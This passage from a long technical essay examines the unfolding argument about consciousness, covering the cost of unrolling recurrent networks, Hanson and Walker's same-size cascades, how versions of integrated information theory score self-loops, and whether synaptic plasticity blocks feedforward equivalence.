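A circuit of only 20 on/off units with one binary input has up to 2²⁰ states, roughly a million. The table below compares four ways of building a feedforward equivalent for a run of 1,024 steps (about a second), counting at least one unit for each lookup-table entry and ignoring constant factors. The chunk method, which Liu and colleagues mention only to set aside, handles 32 steps at a time by looking up what each 32-bit input does to each state.

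| Method | Stages in sequence | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | 1,024 | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Lookup in chunks of 32 steps | 32 | 10¹⁷ |
| Combining tables in pairs | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| One lookup table for all histories | 1 | 10³⁰⁸ |

Unrolling produces by far the deepest network, but also the smallest, because it only has to carry the current state, which takes 20 units. The pairwise method needs a table entry for each of the million possible states. For 86 billion on/off neurons, the number of states would have about 26 billion digits, and even the table for one millisecond would need an entry for each state. The pairwise method is therefore little use for a brain, even though its logarithmic depth reduces 80 years to 173 layers.

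A network with a convenient structure can have a smaller feedforward equivalent. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can reproduce the toggle by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd or even. A machine that moves left and right along a row of positions, stopping at the ends, needs only two layers however long the row is. They also prove that a large class of machines, which they call solvable, has equivalents whose depth doesn't depend on T. But the guaranteed width for that class can be doubly exponential in the number of states, so for a machine with only ten states it can be a number with around a thousand digits. Nobody has shown that a brain has the kind of structure that would allow a small equivalent.

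Recurrent networks in general probably have no feedforward equivalent that is both small and shallow. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the required depth depends on precision, the number of bits a network uses to store its state. If the precision can grow as a power of the input length n, some nonlinear recurrent networks can solve P-complete problems. These are the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, and most computer scientists believe that no circuit of polynomial size can solve them with a depth close to log n. If the precision grows only as log n, a depth of about (log n)² is enough and is probably necessary. For sequences of 64,000 to a million items, that is a depth of roughly 256 to 400, compared with 16 to 20 for a depth of log n. Recurrent networks that update their state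 linearly need a depth close to log n.

A recurrent network that forgets is easier to convert into a shallow feedforward one. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) describes contractive networks, which forget in the way that Miller and Hardt's stable networks do. Such a network is equivalent to about log T stacked layers of linear systems, each of which a parallel method can evaluate in about log T rounds. This avoids listing states, but combining linear steps generally requires multiplying matrices with an entry for every pair of units. For 86 billion neurons, one such matrix has 7 × 10²¹ entries, compared with 86 billion units in one unrolled copy, so reducing the depth again greatly increases the size.

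### Which networks can realistically be unrolled

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte draw a distinction that P2 leaves out. They call a network realistic if it satisfies the constraints on the system that has to use it. In neuroscience, this means that it fits in the animal's brain and doesn't need more depth or more processing steps than the animal can manage. In engineering, it means that available hardware can train and run it.

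Some realistic recurrent networks stay realistic when unrolled. For example, a visual system might use a single sweep of feedback to prepare for an expected object, then a single forward sweep to interpret the image. Unrolling this adds only a few layers. Deep feedforward networks used in computer vision also look rather like unrolled recurrent ones. Residual networks, a widely used type with connections that skip layers, become formally equivalent to recurrent networks when their layers are forced to share the same connection strengths. In work cited by van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, they performed about as well on standard image tests with this constraint as without it.

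Other recurrent networks become unrealistic when unrolled. For example, a network that tracks a moving object by predicting its next position and correcting the prediction with each new glimpse needs, when unrolled, another set of areas and connections for every moment it tracks the object. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte find these networks especially interesting because no feedforward network could replace them in a real animal.

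Recurrence saves hardware, but not necessarily computation. The confidence-based image classifier from the previous section reportedly used about as many arithmetic operations on average as three feedforward classifiers at matched accuracy, but it reused the same parts to carry them out. Reuse also means that an animal has fewer connection strengths to learn from experience or encode in its genome. But reuse is only possible when the same operation is useful at many stages, so not every deep feedforward network can be converted into a small recurrent one.

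The distinction explains why a biologist should expect to find loops in brains. It doesn't contradict P2, but it shows that the feedforward system in the argument is often one that evolution could never have produced.

### Evolving agents with only a few units

Supporters of IIT have tested whether a shortage of units favours loops. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved simple simulated agents to play a game resembling Tetris. Each agent had eight on/off units, of which two were sensors, two were motors and up to four were hidden units in between. Blocks of different sizes drifted sideways as they fell, and the agent had to catch some sizes and avoid others.

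Each population had 100 agents that started with no connections. Their genomes mutated, and agents that handled more of 128 test blocks correctly were more likely to reproduce. After 60,000 generations, the researchers traced one line of descent and calculated Φ for its networks. They did this 50 times for each of four tasks, which differed in how much the agents had to remember. In the first task, an agent could identify a large block immediately because it covered both sensors. The fourth task required agents to combine information from at least three earlier steps.

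| Task | Block sizes to catch | Block sizes to avoid | Best score with Φ = 0 | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 96.1% | 100% (temporarily) |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In the first task, 13 of the 50 lines reached a perfect score, and seven of those had a Φ of zero. In the second, 22 were perfect, but only six had a Φ of zero. In the fourth, all eight lines that scored above 90% had a Φ above zero. Disabling one sensor in the first task forced the agents to rely more on memory and also led to networks with higher Φ. A follow-up, *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015), attributes the advantage of high-Φ agents to fitting more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections.

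The zero-Φ networks in this comparison are not all strictly feedforward, because IIT also assigns a Φ of zero to a network whose only loops are self-loops, connections by which a unit's state depends on its own previous state. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate a zero-Φ agent that performed the first task perfectly and had two self-loops. Networks with no loops are a subset of the zero-Φ networks, so with at most four hidden units, their best possible score could not exceed that of the whole group. If anything, the results probably understate how much a strict ban on loops would reduce performance.

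Evolution may also have favoured high-Φ networks for a reason other than size. Among agents with perfect scores in the first task, those with Φ above zero showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, while those with a Φ of zero showed 44. If there are more ways to succeed with loops between units, random mutation is more likely to find one. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a zero-Φ network with four hidden units might solve the fourth task, even though none evolved to do it. They also grant that a zero-Φ network could solve any task with enough units and time steps.

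### What each side makes of efficiency

Doerig and colleagues use the larger size of feedforward networks to explain why brains have loops. A brain has to fit inside a small skull and run on limited energy, and recurrence makes that possible. They think waking brains probably have high Φ because integrating information efficiently is useful. Φ could then be a good practical indicator of consciousness in humans without being consciousness itself.

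Albantakis and colleagues interpret the same advantage differently. If consciousness is integrated information, as IIT holds, the benefits of integration in complex environments could explain why consciousness evolved. Their experiment cannot show which interpretation is right, because both predict that agents with few units and demanding tasks will evolve loops. The limited size of the skull is a good reason to expect recurrence in any animal that has to remember things, whether or not recurrence is related to experience.

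The link between loops and efficiency also has exceptions. Doerig and colleagues say that feedforward networks carry out image recognition more efficiently than recurrent ones. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* presents recurrent systems whose feedforward equivalents have the same number of states.

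## Same-size equivalents and what counts as feedforward

The objection from size would fail if a recurrent network had a feedforward equivalent with no more parts than the original. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Jake Hanson and Sara Walker come close to this with small networks. They rearrange networks with a positive Φ so that influence between units runs one way only. The new networks have exactly as many states as the originals, can run for an unlimited time, and have a Φ of zero under the version of IIT current in 2019. But some of their units still depend on their own previous state, so it is open to dispute whether the networks are feedforward.

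### Automata and cascades

The method comes from automata theory. An automaton's rule gives the next state for each combination of state and input, but it doesn't specify how the machine stores its states. A vending machine that has received three coins might store 011 in its memory, or 110. Either code works if the machine moves to the right state when the fourth coin arrives.

Two automata are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of states turns one into the other, so they have the same number of states. A homomorphism is looser because several states of one machine may correspond to a single state of the other. The larger machine still reproduces everything the smaller one does, but it uses more states than necessary.

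A cascade is a chain of components in which each component may depend on the external input, its own state and the states of earlier components, but not those of later ones. A one-way cut from later components to earlier ones therefore removes no connections, so the cascade as a whole has a Φ of zero under IIT.

By the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, every automaton has a cascade that reproduces it. Maler and Pnueli's *On the Cascaded Decomposition of Automata* states the theorem for components in which each input acts as either a permutation or a reset. A permutation rearranges the component's states without merging any, as when the toggle swaps 0 and 1. A reset sends the component to one particular state, whatever its previous state. The theorem guarantees only a homomorphism, so the cascade may be much larger than the original. Hanson and Walker therefore looked for machines with an isomorphic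 cascade, which needs no extra states.

### Removing the loop between two gates

Their first example has two on/off units, and each unit reads both itself and the other. At each step, the AND unit comes on if both units were on, and the OR unit comes on if at least one was. Hanson and Walker report a positive Φ for this network in every state. Its four states behave as follows, with the new code that the method produces in the last column:

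| State | AND unit, OR unit | Next state | New units U, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | A | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | B | 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 0 | B | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | D | 0, 1 |

The aim is to recode the states so that one unit can update without reading the other. Any unit splits the four states into two groups, those in which it is off and those in which it is on. For its next value to depend only on its present value, states in the same group must lead to states that also share a group. Hanson and Walker call a split with this property a preserved partition.

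Neither of the original units provides one. The AND unit is on in both C and D, but it turns off when C moves to B and stays on when D stays at D. The OR unit is off in both A and C, but it stays off after A and turns on when C moves to B. Each unit's next state therefore depends on the other unit's current state.

Grouping A with D and B with C works. A, B and D stay where they are and C moves to B, so no state leaves its group. The new unit U is 0 in A and D, and 1 in B and C. U therefore never changes, so it just copies its own previous value.

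The other new unit, V, must have a different value in each of the two states in a group. Let V be 0 in A and C, and 1 in B and D. V's next value is 0 from state A and 1 from the other three states. Since A is the only state in which U and V are both 0, V's next value is U OR V.

The two units no longer form a loop, because V receives input from U but sends none back. The new network has the same four states and the same transitions between them, and Hanson and Walker describe the difference as only a permutation of labels.

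However, the permutation can affect anything connected to the network. A lamp wired to the original AND unit lights up in states C and D. In the new network, U and V differ only in those states, so the lamp needs an extra XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of its inputs is on. A lamp wired to the OR unit needs no extra gate, because V has the same value as the OR unit in every state. Networks with the same number of states can therefore need different numbers of parts, although the difference here is only one gate.

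### Three gates and a tollbooth

The main example in the 2019 paper has three units and eight states. Two of the units are XNOR gates, which are on when their inputs match, and one is an XOR gate. Φ is positive in every state for which it can be calculated. (The theory does not define it for states that the network can never reach.)

Recoding this network takes three nested preserved partitions. They divide the eight states into two groups of four, then into pairs, then into single states, and each division determines the value of one new unit. In the recoded network, one unit flips at every step, another copies itself and so never changes, and the third copies the second. The recoding is not unique, since a different first division would have produced a first unit that copies itself.

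The new code shows how little the network does. After one step, the third unit matches the second, and from then on the network alternates between two states. Hanson and Walker say that the computation has redundancies and does not appear to need the full power of three bits.

Hanson and Walker give a more useful example in their follow-up paper, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020). They design two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after every eighth quarter. Both circuits store the count in three flip-flops, which are one-bit memory devices. For the first circuit, they assign codes to the eight counts at random. The flip-flops then depend on one another in both directions, and Φ is positive in all eight states.

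The second circuit counts in ordinary binary. The lowest bit flips with every coin, the middle bit flips when the lowest is 1, and the highest bit flips when the other two are both 1. Higher bits depend on lower ones but not the reverse, so Φ is zero. A count of zero has the code 000 in both circuits, so the same signal lifts the barrier, and a driver could not tell the two booths apart.

Hanson and Walker apply the unfolding argument's dilemma to the two booths. The booths behave alike, so judging them by behaviour implies that IIT is wrong about one of them. Judging them by their internal code would not test the theory independently, because IIT calculates Φ from that code.

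In defense of IIT, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* accepts that two systems with the same overall dynamics can differ in integrated information, but argues that their components interact in very different ways and that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure rather than on what it does. The circuits support the first part of this reply, since turning one booth into the other would mean moving real connections, not just renaming states. According to the unfolding argument, no experiment can show whether those connections matter to consciousness.

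### Why these equivalents have no horizon

The lowest bit of the binary tollbooth is the toggle, with a coin as its input of 1. No feedforward network can follow a toggle indefinitely, but this circuit can because the bit takes its own previous value as an input. U and V in the two-gate example also take their own previous values as inputs, as do two of the three new units in the three-gate example.

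A self-loop holds the trace of an input in one place instead of passing it down a finite chain of layers. The tollbooth's flip-flop can store whether the number of coins is odd or even for as long as it works, without additional units.

Hanson and Walker call their cascades feed-forward because no influence returns from a later unit to an earlier one. If any path from a unit back to itself counts as a loop, the cascades are recurrent networks with fewer loops than the originals, so they are not a counterexample to the time limit. But they show that a network can avoid the limit, sometimes without adding states, if its builder removes only the loops between units.

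### Which systems can keep their size

Each of these examples has only one input signal, either the passage of time or the arrival of a coin, whereas a brain receives inputs that vary from moment to moment. Hanson and Walker point out that with a single signal, there is no environmental reason to prefer one internal code to another. With several signals, the same partitions have to be preserved under all of them, which is much harder.

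Adding one button to the tollbooth is enough to make this fail. Suppose the button refunds a driver who has paid exactly one quarter and otherwise does nothing. The first unit of any three-unit cascade must record whether the count is odd or even, because that is the only division of the eight counts into two equal groups that coins preserve. But the button changes a count of one to zero and leaves a count of three unchanged, so the first unit would need the rest of the count to update correctly. No three-unit cascade can therefore run this booth.

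Even without varying input, many systems have no isomorphic cascade. Hanson and Walker say that sufficiently complex eight-state computations need the full capacity of three bits and "cannot be generated without feedback". They mean feedback between the three units, since a larger cascade still exists by the Krohn-Rhodes theorem. They know of no general way to tell in advance whether a system has a same-size equivalent, although its transitions must be highly symmetric.

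Even a toll of seven quarters would rule out a cascade of on/off units. The first unit reads only itself and the coin, so it settles into a cycle of one or two coins. Each further unit can at most double the length of the cycle, because when the units before it have completed a cycle, the new unit is either back at its starting value or at the only other value it can have. The possible lengths are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a cycle of seven is impossible however many units the cascade has.

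The Krohn-Rhodes theorem still holds here because it allows a single component with seven states. But building that component from on/off units requires loops between them, which the cascade was supposed to avoid. Hanson and Walker conclude from the theorem that every system with a positive Φ has a cascade with a Φ of zero, but this does not follow for networks of on/off units.

For decades it was unclear how large a cascade had to be in general, because the early proofs gave no explicit size limit. In *Tight Bounds on the Complexity of Cascaded Decomposition of Automata* (1990), Maler and Pnueli proved that the size never needs to grow more than exponentially with the size of the original automaton, and that it sometimes has to grow that fast. The automata they used to prove the second result require exponentially large cascades when the cascades contain only resets and no permutations.

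Size here means the number of entries in the transition tables, not the number of units. Each additional on/off unit in a cascade roughly doubles the number of entries, because its table must cover every combination of the earlier units' values. If the number of entries is exponential in the original's number of states, the number of units can therefore be roughly proportional to the number of states. The 20-unit circuit in the previous section has about a million states, so its cascade might in a bad case need about a million units, compared with about 20,000 for unrolling over 1,024 steps.

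The cascade would work for a run of any length, so it would become the smaller option for runs of more than about 50,000 steps, or 50 seconds at a millisecond per step. For a brain, which can have vastly more states, it would be impractically large in the worst case. The same-size examples therefore do not answer the size objection in general, but they do refute the claim that removing the loops between units always makes a network larger.

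### How integrated information theory scores a self-loop

A cascade as a whole has a Φ of zero, with or without self-loops. But IIT allows a part of a system to be conscious even when the whole is not, and the smallest possible part is a single unit. A unit without a self-loop has no effect on itself, so its Φ is zero. The Φ of a unit with a self-loop depends on the version of IIT.

Hanson and Walker used version 3.0, which Oizumi and colleagues published in 2014. Calculating Φ in that version requires cutting the system in two, and a single unit cannot be divided. PyPhi, the software that researchers use to calculate Φ, therefore sets the Φ of a self-looping unit to zero by default. This is why the evolved agents in the Tetris-like game could have self-loops and still score zero. The zero that Hanson and Walker rely on is partly a convention, since PyPhi's settings page, *conf*, also offers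 an option that allows a positive value, which an older edition of the PyPhi manual fixed at 0.5.

Version 4.0 replaces the convention with a rule that has the opposite result. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, explain that a single unit is irreducible by definition, so all the information it specifies about itself counts as integrated. Take a unit that copies itself and is now on. It will certainly be on at the next step. If its present state were unknown, with on and off equally likely, the probability would be one half. Its score for effects is:

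1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1.

The calculation for causes gives the same result, so the unit has integrated information of 1. A unit that flips at every step also scores 1. Under version 4.0, then, the binary tollbooth contains some integrated information, because its lowest bit has some by itself.

The original two-gate network also scores differently under version 4.0, which evaluates connections in the network's actual state. When the AND unit is off, it will stay off whatever the OR unit does, so cutting the connection from OR to AND makes no difference. When both units are on, the OR unit will stay on whatever the AND unit does, so cutting the connection from AND to OR makes no difference. These cases cover every state the network can return to, and the network as a whole scores zero in all of them. The three-gate network keeps a positive score because an XOR or XNOR gate responds to a change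 in any one of its inputs.

Mayner and colleagues propose a further revision, under which a system must also provide itself with alternatives. They argue that a self-copying unit that is on has only one possible next state, so from its own perspective there is no difference for it to make. They measure the availability of alternatives by −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the state the system specifies. A system's integrated information cannot be higher than this number. In a system without any randomness, p is 1, so both the number and the system's integrated information are zero.

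The following table gives the scores for systems without randomness, in states they can reach:

| Version of IIT | Unit that copies itself | Two-gate network (AND, OR) | Three-gate network (XNOR, XNOR, XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 by default | above 0 | above 0 |
| 4.0 | 1 | 0 | above 0 |
| 2025 proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If IIT's supporters adopt the 2025 proposal, Hanson and Walker's pairs no longer show a disagreement between the theory and behaviour, since both members of every pair score zero. But a self-loop with a little noise scores above zero. For a unit that copies itself correctly 90% of the time, the alternatives come to −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15, and the information it specifies comes to 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.76. Its score is the smaller number, 0.15. Neurons are noisy, so the noisy case is more relevant to a brain.

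The unfolding argument strictly needs only two systems with the same behaviour that a theory treats differently, and neither has to score zero throughout. The three-gate pair still meets this requirement under version 4.0, since three units form a whole in the original and only isolated single units score above zero in the cascade. But the argument loses the simple contrast between a conscious system and one with no consciousness at all. Keeping that contrast under every version of IIT requires networks without self-loops, which have a horizon.

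Recurrent processing theory has no rule for self-loops, but it is about signals between visual areas, and a neuron whose own activity lingers sends nothing back to an earlier area. A cascade would probably work as well as a strictly feedforward network in an argument against this theory, and it would have no time limit.

This only makes sense if the components of the cascade are small. If we count the whole visual system as one component, all its internal recurrence becomes a self-loop, and the system is a cascade with a single member. The theory could then no longer distinguish cascades from other systems.

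### Neurons, memory cells and reused circuits

A strict ban on self-loops is harder to apply to a physical object than to a diagram. After a brief input, a neuron's voltage takes some milliseconds to return to rest, so its next state depends partly on its present one, even if none of its connections lead back to it. If a sliding window's chain of delays were made of real neurons, there would be no loops between the units, but each unit's state would still depend partly on its own earlier state.

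Whether a chain of delays built from memory cells counts as feedforward depends on the time scale. At every clock tick, each cell takes a new value from its neighbour, so its value does not depend on its own value at the previous tick, and the chain is feedforward from tick to tick. Between ticks, each cell has to hold its value, commonly with two gates that feed each other. These gates form a loop, so a chain built this way is not feedforward on a scale of nanoseconds.

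Kanai and Ma explain that under IIT's exclusion postulate, a system is conscious at only one grain, the one at which it is most irreducible. People applying IIT therefore cannot choose whichever time scale is convenient. To know that a feedforward implant's Φ is zero, its builder would have to examine the gates inside its memory cells as well as the connections between the cells.

The diagram of an unrolled network differs much more from the machine when the network runs on an ordinary computer. The processor calculates one layer, stores the results in memory, and feeds them back into the same arithmetic circuits to calculate the next. The diagram has a thousand separate copies of the network, but the machine uses one set of circuits a thousand times, which is much closer to the recurrent original.

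This matters for the claim that a feedforward system produced the outputs, but not for comparing behaviour, because the outputs are still correct. IIT applies to the physical machine, which is also why its supporters deny that a computer simulating a brain would share the brain's consciousness. A computer that runs an unrolled network is therefore not the unconscious twin that the unfolding argument describes.

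### Using every part only once

Kanai and Ma describe what a physically feedforward build would look like for a very small system. It has two on/off variables, x and y, and an input u. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, and the output is x:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t).

Suppose both variables start at 0 and a single pulse arrives at step 0. At step 1, y is 1. At step 2, that 1 has moved to x, and at step 3 it is back in y. The output then alternates between on and off at each step until another pulse arrives.

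A recurrent build needs two registers, one for x and one for y, which it overwrites at every step. For the feedforward build, Kanai and Ma fix a horizon T and lay out separate physical nodes for x(t) and y(t) at every step t from 0 to T. A gate computes each node once, and no later step overwrites it. For any input of up to T steps, the feedforward build produces exactly the same outputs as the recurrent one.

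At one millisecond per step, an hour of blinking takes 3.6 million steps, so the unfolded network needs about 7.2 million nodes, while the recurrent one needs two registers. Almost every node does its work within a single millisecond, and the next hour needs another 7.2 million. The input also has to reach a different node at each step.

Kanai and Ma's rule is stricter than avoiding loops requires. An unrolled network that runs in real time overwrites each unit at every step, but the new values never depend on that unit's earlier ones. The rule's advantage is that an inspector could check it part by part, since a part that only ever takes one value cannot influence its own later values. But each node still has to hold its value until the next one has read it, so the question about what happens inside a memory cell is not fully resolved.

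Kanai and Ma use the example to show that a test of inputs and outputs can miss a difference in internal structure. In the recurrent build, one register stores y throughout, so an experimenter who holds it at 0 changes everything that follows. The feedforward build has no such register, so she would have to hold y(0), y(1), y(2) and all the rest at 0 to get the same effect. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that the two builds behave alike from outside, and that a theory about internal organisation can still distinguish them.

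They leave open whether the persistent register matters to consciousness. A defender of the unfolding argument will object that experiments can't settle this. By premise P4, an experiment on the register shows only which system has a register, as would a recording from inside the network.

Hanson and Walker's cascades also differ from the originals in this way, although they have persistent parts. In the two-gate example, the original AND unit is off when U and V are equal, so holding it off means keeping U and V equal at every step, which requires controlling both together.

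But Kanai and Ma also argue that a unit need not be a single piece of hardware, since a combination of several pieces may capture a system's own organisation better. On that view, "whether U and V differ" could be as genuine a unit as U, and the two-gate network and its cascade might be the same system described in two ways. The different results IIT 3.0 gives for them depend on treating the individual gates as the units.

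## Whether a feedforward equivalent can learn while it runs

The feedforward equivalents described so far copy networks whose connections stay fixed. A brain's connections change as it works, and some researchers argue that it therefore cannot be unfolded. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, 2025) develops this objection most fully, and a journal version appeared in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in June 2026. Vikas O'Reilly-Shah is an anaesthesiologist with his own theory of consciousness, based on recurrent networks with plasticity. Aaron Schurger also co-wrote the original unfolding argument with Doerig and colleagues.

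O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues claim that plasticity destroys the equivalence between a recurrent network and its feedforward counterpart. They offer proofs based on history dependence, dynamical systems, information theory, stability under perturbation, growth in complexity and limited resources. The feedforward network in their conclusion is always "static", meaning that its connections never change.

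Closer To Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, a summary that O'Reilly-Shah checked himself, states that no static feedforward network can stay equivalent to a plastic recurrent one "over unbounded time". The recurrent network keeps changing itself in ways that affect its later behaviour, and a fixed architecture can't follow those changes. The natural reply is that connection strengths are just more state, so a builder can unroll them along with the rest of the network's state.

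### One synapse that learns

A single connection is enough to test the reply. Let it carry an input x to an output unit with strength w, so that the output is y = wx. After each step, w increases by 0.5xy. This is a simple Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. With an initial strength of 1 and three inputs of 1, the synapse behaves as follows:

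| Step | Input x | Strength w | Output y = wx | Increase in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.125 |

The input is the same each time, but the output grows. A device that responds only to the current input would give the same output three times, so it would be wrong at least twice.

However, the third output is a fixed function of the three inputs. Since y = wx, the increase 0.5xy equals 0.5x²w, so each step multiplies w by 1 + 0.5x². The third output is therefore:

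y(3) = x(3) × (1 + 0.5x(1)²) × (1 + 0.5x(2)²).

For inputs of 1, 1 and 1, this gives 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For inputs of 2, 0 and 1, it gives 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, which the plastic synapse also produces. The formula stays the same from one run to the next, so a feedforward network with fixed connections can hold the earlier inputs in a chain of delays, calculate the two factors and multiply them. If its units can't multiply exactly, enough of them can approximate the result as closely as desired for inputs within a bounded range.

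The same reasoning applies to a whole network, because the rule by which the connections change stays the same even though the connections don't. Let a(t) stand for the activity of all the units, W(t) for all the connection strengths and u(t) for the input. The network follows two rules:

a(t+1) = f(a(t), W(t), u(t))

W(t+1) = g(W(t), a(t), u(t)).

The rules for updating the network's activity and its connection strengths W can be treated as one rule applied to a longer state that contains both, so unrolling works as before. If the network can grow new connections, W includes every possible connection, each with a strength of zero until it forms. If experience also changes the learning rule, for example by slowing learning, the state also includes the quantities that control that rule.

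Neuroscientists describe learning networks in this way. Clark and Abbott (2024), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, model neurons and the connections between them as two sets of interacting variables. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) also describes neural activity and connection strengths with a single system of equations, in which both change together and the network learns while it runs.

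### What the proofs can rule out

If a run's length is fixed in advance, no proof can rule out a static feedforward network that receives the whole input history. The formula for the third output describes such a network, and each extra step adds one factor to the formula. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues' result would therefore be false if it covered these cases.

The result holds for a synapse like this one if time is unlimited. Two histories that differ only in whether the first input is 1 or 0 leave the synapse with different strengths, however many zeros follow. A finite feedforward network eventually retains no information about the first input, so it responds to the next 1 the same way after either history. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a recurrent network that runs forever has an infinitely deep feedforward equivalent,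 but neither infinite time nor infinite depth is biologically plausible.

But the toggle, whose connections never change, causes the same failure in a feedforward network. In both cases, the feedforward network fails because its horizon is shorter than the time the original retains a trace, whether in a connection or in a unit's activity. Plasticity therefore gives no new reason to doubt that feedforward equivalents exist for every finite run.

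The result is much stronger if "feedforward" means having no memory at all. Antikythera's *Ourselves* describes feedforward artificial networks as timeless and memoryless by definition, because they evaluate each input independently. At the second step, such a network can no longer reproduce the learning synapse, or even a single delay unit, which doesn't learn. The unfolding argument relies on feedforward networks that carry information forward from earlier inputs, as unrolled networks and sliding windows do.

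Closer To Truth's summary also argues that a brain constantly interacts with its surroundings, so nobody can specify its inputs in advance. This would be a problem for a network that could handle only one expected series of inputs, but a feedforward equivalent has to give the correct output for every series that could occur within its horizon.

Suppose an experimenter questions a learner and its feedforward equivalent separately, choosing each question after hearing the last answer. Both give the same answer to the same first question, so she has no reason to choose a different second question for one of them. Their second answers then match too, and so on until the horizon ends. If she chooses questions at random, the equivalent still answers as the learner would have answered the same questions.

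### Rapid changes and lasting changes

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues narrowed their claim when they revised *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*. An earlier abstract introduces networks with "rapid" plasticity but states the result for plasticity in general. The later one states it only for rapid plasticity and calls this a boundary condition on the unfolding argument. It explains how fast the plasticity must be only by reference to "perception-relevant timescales", which presumably means fast enough to affect a perception while it is happening.

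According to *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity* (2026), studies of short-term plasticity show that some real synapses change while neurons are computing. In one common form, a synapse that has just sent several impulses has less chemical transmitter left for the next one, so its effect weakens until the supply recovers.

The restriction to rapid plasticity makes sense for short experiments. A feedforward network that treats connection strengths as constants will be nearly right if they change by 0.1% during a half-second masking trial, but if they change by 50%, the network needs some way to calculate the changes.

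However, it is how long a change lasts, and not how fast it happens, that determines whether a static network can keep up indefinitely. Suppose that a second synapse also starts with a strength of 1, but half of any strength above 1 disappears at each step. It learns by adding 0.2xy, with inputs between 0 and 1. If e is the amount by which its strength exceeds 1, the rule is:

e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.2x(t)²(1 + e(t)).

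If two such synapses with different strengths receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks by at least 30% per step. The excess e never exceeds 2/3, so after 13 shared inputs the two strengths differ by less than 0.007. A static feedforward network with a sliding window over the present input and the previous 13 can therefore reproduce the output to within 0.007, however long the run, even though the synapse changes whenever it receives an input.

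This is a counterexample to the unqualified claim that rapid plasticity destroys equivalence, unless equivalence has to be exact. But the approximation theorems behind P2 do not guarantee an exact match, and no experiment can measure outputs with perfect precision.

In a recurrent network, fading connection strengths do not guarantee fading memory. Learned changes also decay in Clark and Abbott's model, but activity in a network's loops could preserve a trace after the connections have returned to normal, as the light sensor's activity does while one light stays on. Plasticity that is both rapid and lasting is even harder for a static network to reproduce. Someone who hears a stranger's name once may remember it for years, so the change has to happen within seconds and last for years.

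### What it costs to unroll the connections

Treating connection strengths as state doesn't extend the horizon, so once the horizon has passed, an unrolled network still loses whatever it learned. With a horizon of one day, the patient with the sound-processing implant could learn a new colleague's voice on Monday but would not recognise it on Wednesday.

The state also becomes much larger. If a network has n units and m connections whose strengths can change, each copy must store n + m numbers instead of n. A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, compared with 86 billion neurons. At one millisecond per step, unrolling one second of activity takes about 10¹⁷ units instead of 8.6 × 10¹³, or more than a thousand times as many.

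This increase is proportionally smaller if size includes connections as well as units. Unrolling already repeats every connection in each copy of the network, so adding a unit to store each connection's strength, and a few more to update it, multiplies the total number of parts by a small constant.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) gives a far more pessimistic estimate, suggesting that a feedforward equivalent of the human brain may need "supra-astronomical resources" to cover even a few hundred milliseconds. Unrolling the brain with all its changing synapses for 300 milliseconds takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ units. Nobody could build that, but it is far smaller than a lookup table for the same period.

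Finite brains pose a similar problem for an argument from growing complexity. If the inputs to the first synapse are all 0 or 1, its strength depends only on how many 1s it has received. After 1,000 steps, there are 1,001 possible strengths, which take about 10 bits to record. The number of bits would keep growing in an ideal synapse with unlimited precision. A real synapse has a limited range and some noise, which limit how much it can reliably store. Learning can therefore keep replacing what the brain stores, but the total can't grow indefinitely. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses stored 5 bits, the brain's connections would hold at most 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, whether it had been learning for ten years or a thousand.

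### Interventions and repair

The 2022 paper also anticipated the part of the objection about perturbation. According to the paper, unrolled systems match the originals only when both restart from the same conditions and run in identical circumstances. If someone intervenes, the feedforward version tends to behave differently, and it can't repair its own structure.

The learning synapse shows that this depends on the construction. If an experimenter resets the synapse's strength, w, to 1 just before the third input, the third output falls from 2.25 to 1. In an unrolled version, one unit holds the value of w for the third step, and setting that unit to 1 has the same effect on the third output and every later one. A lookup table has no unit that stands for w, so the experimenter could not reset it.

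Damage is a harder case than a single reset. When part of a brain stops working, plasticity sometimes allows the rest to take over its function. An unrolled network can reproduce this recovery if the experimenter disables the corresponding part in every later copy, because each copy applies the same learning rule to what remains. Its outputs would worsen and then improve as the original's do, although its own connections would not have changed. Damaging only one copy would give a different result, because no part of the original exists for only one millisecond.

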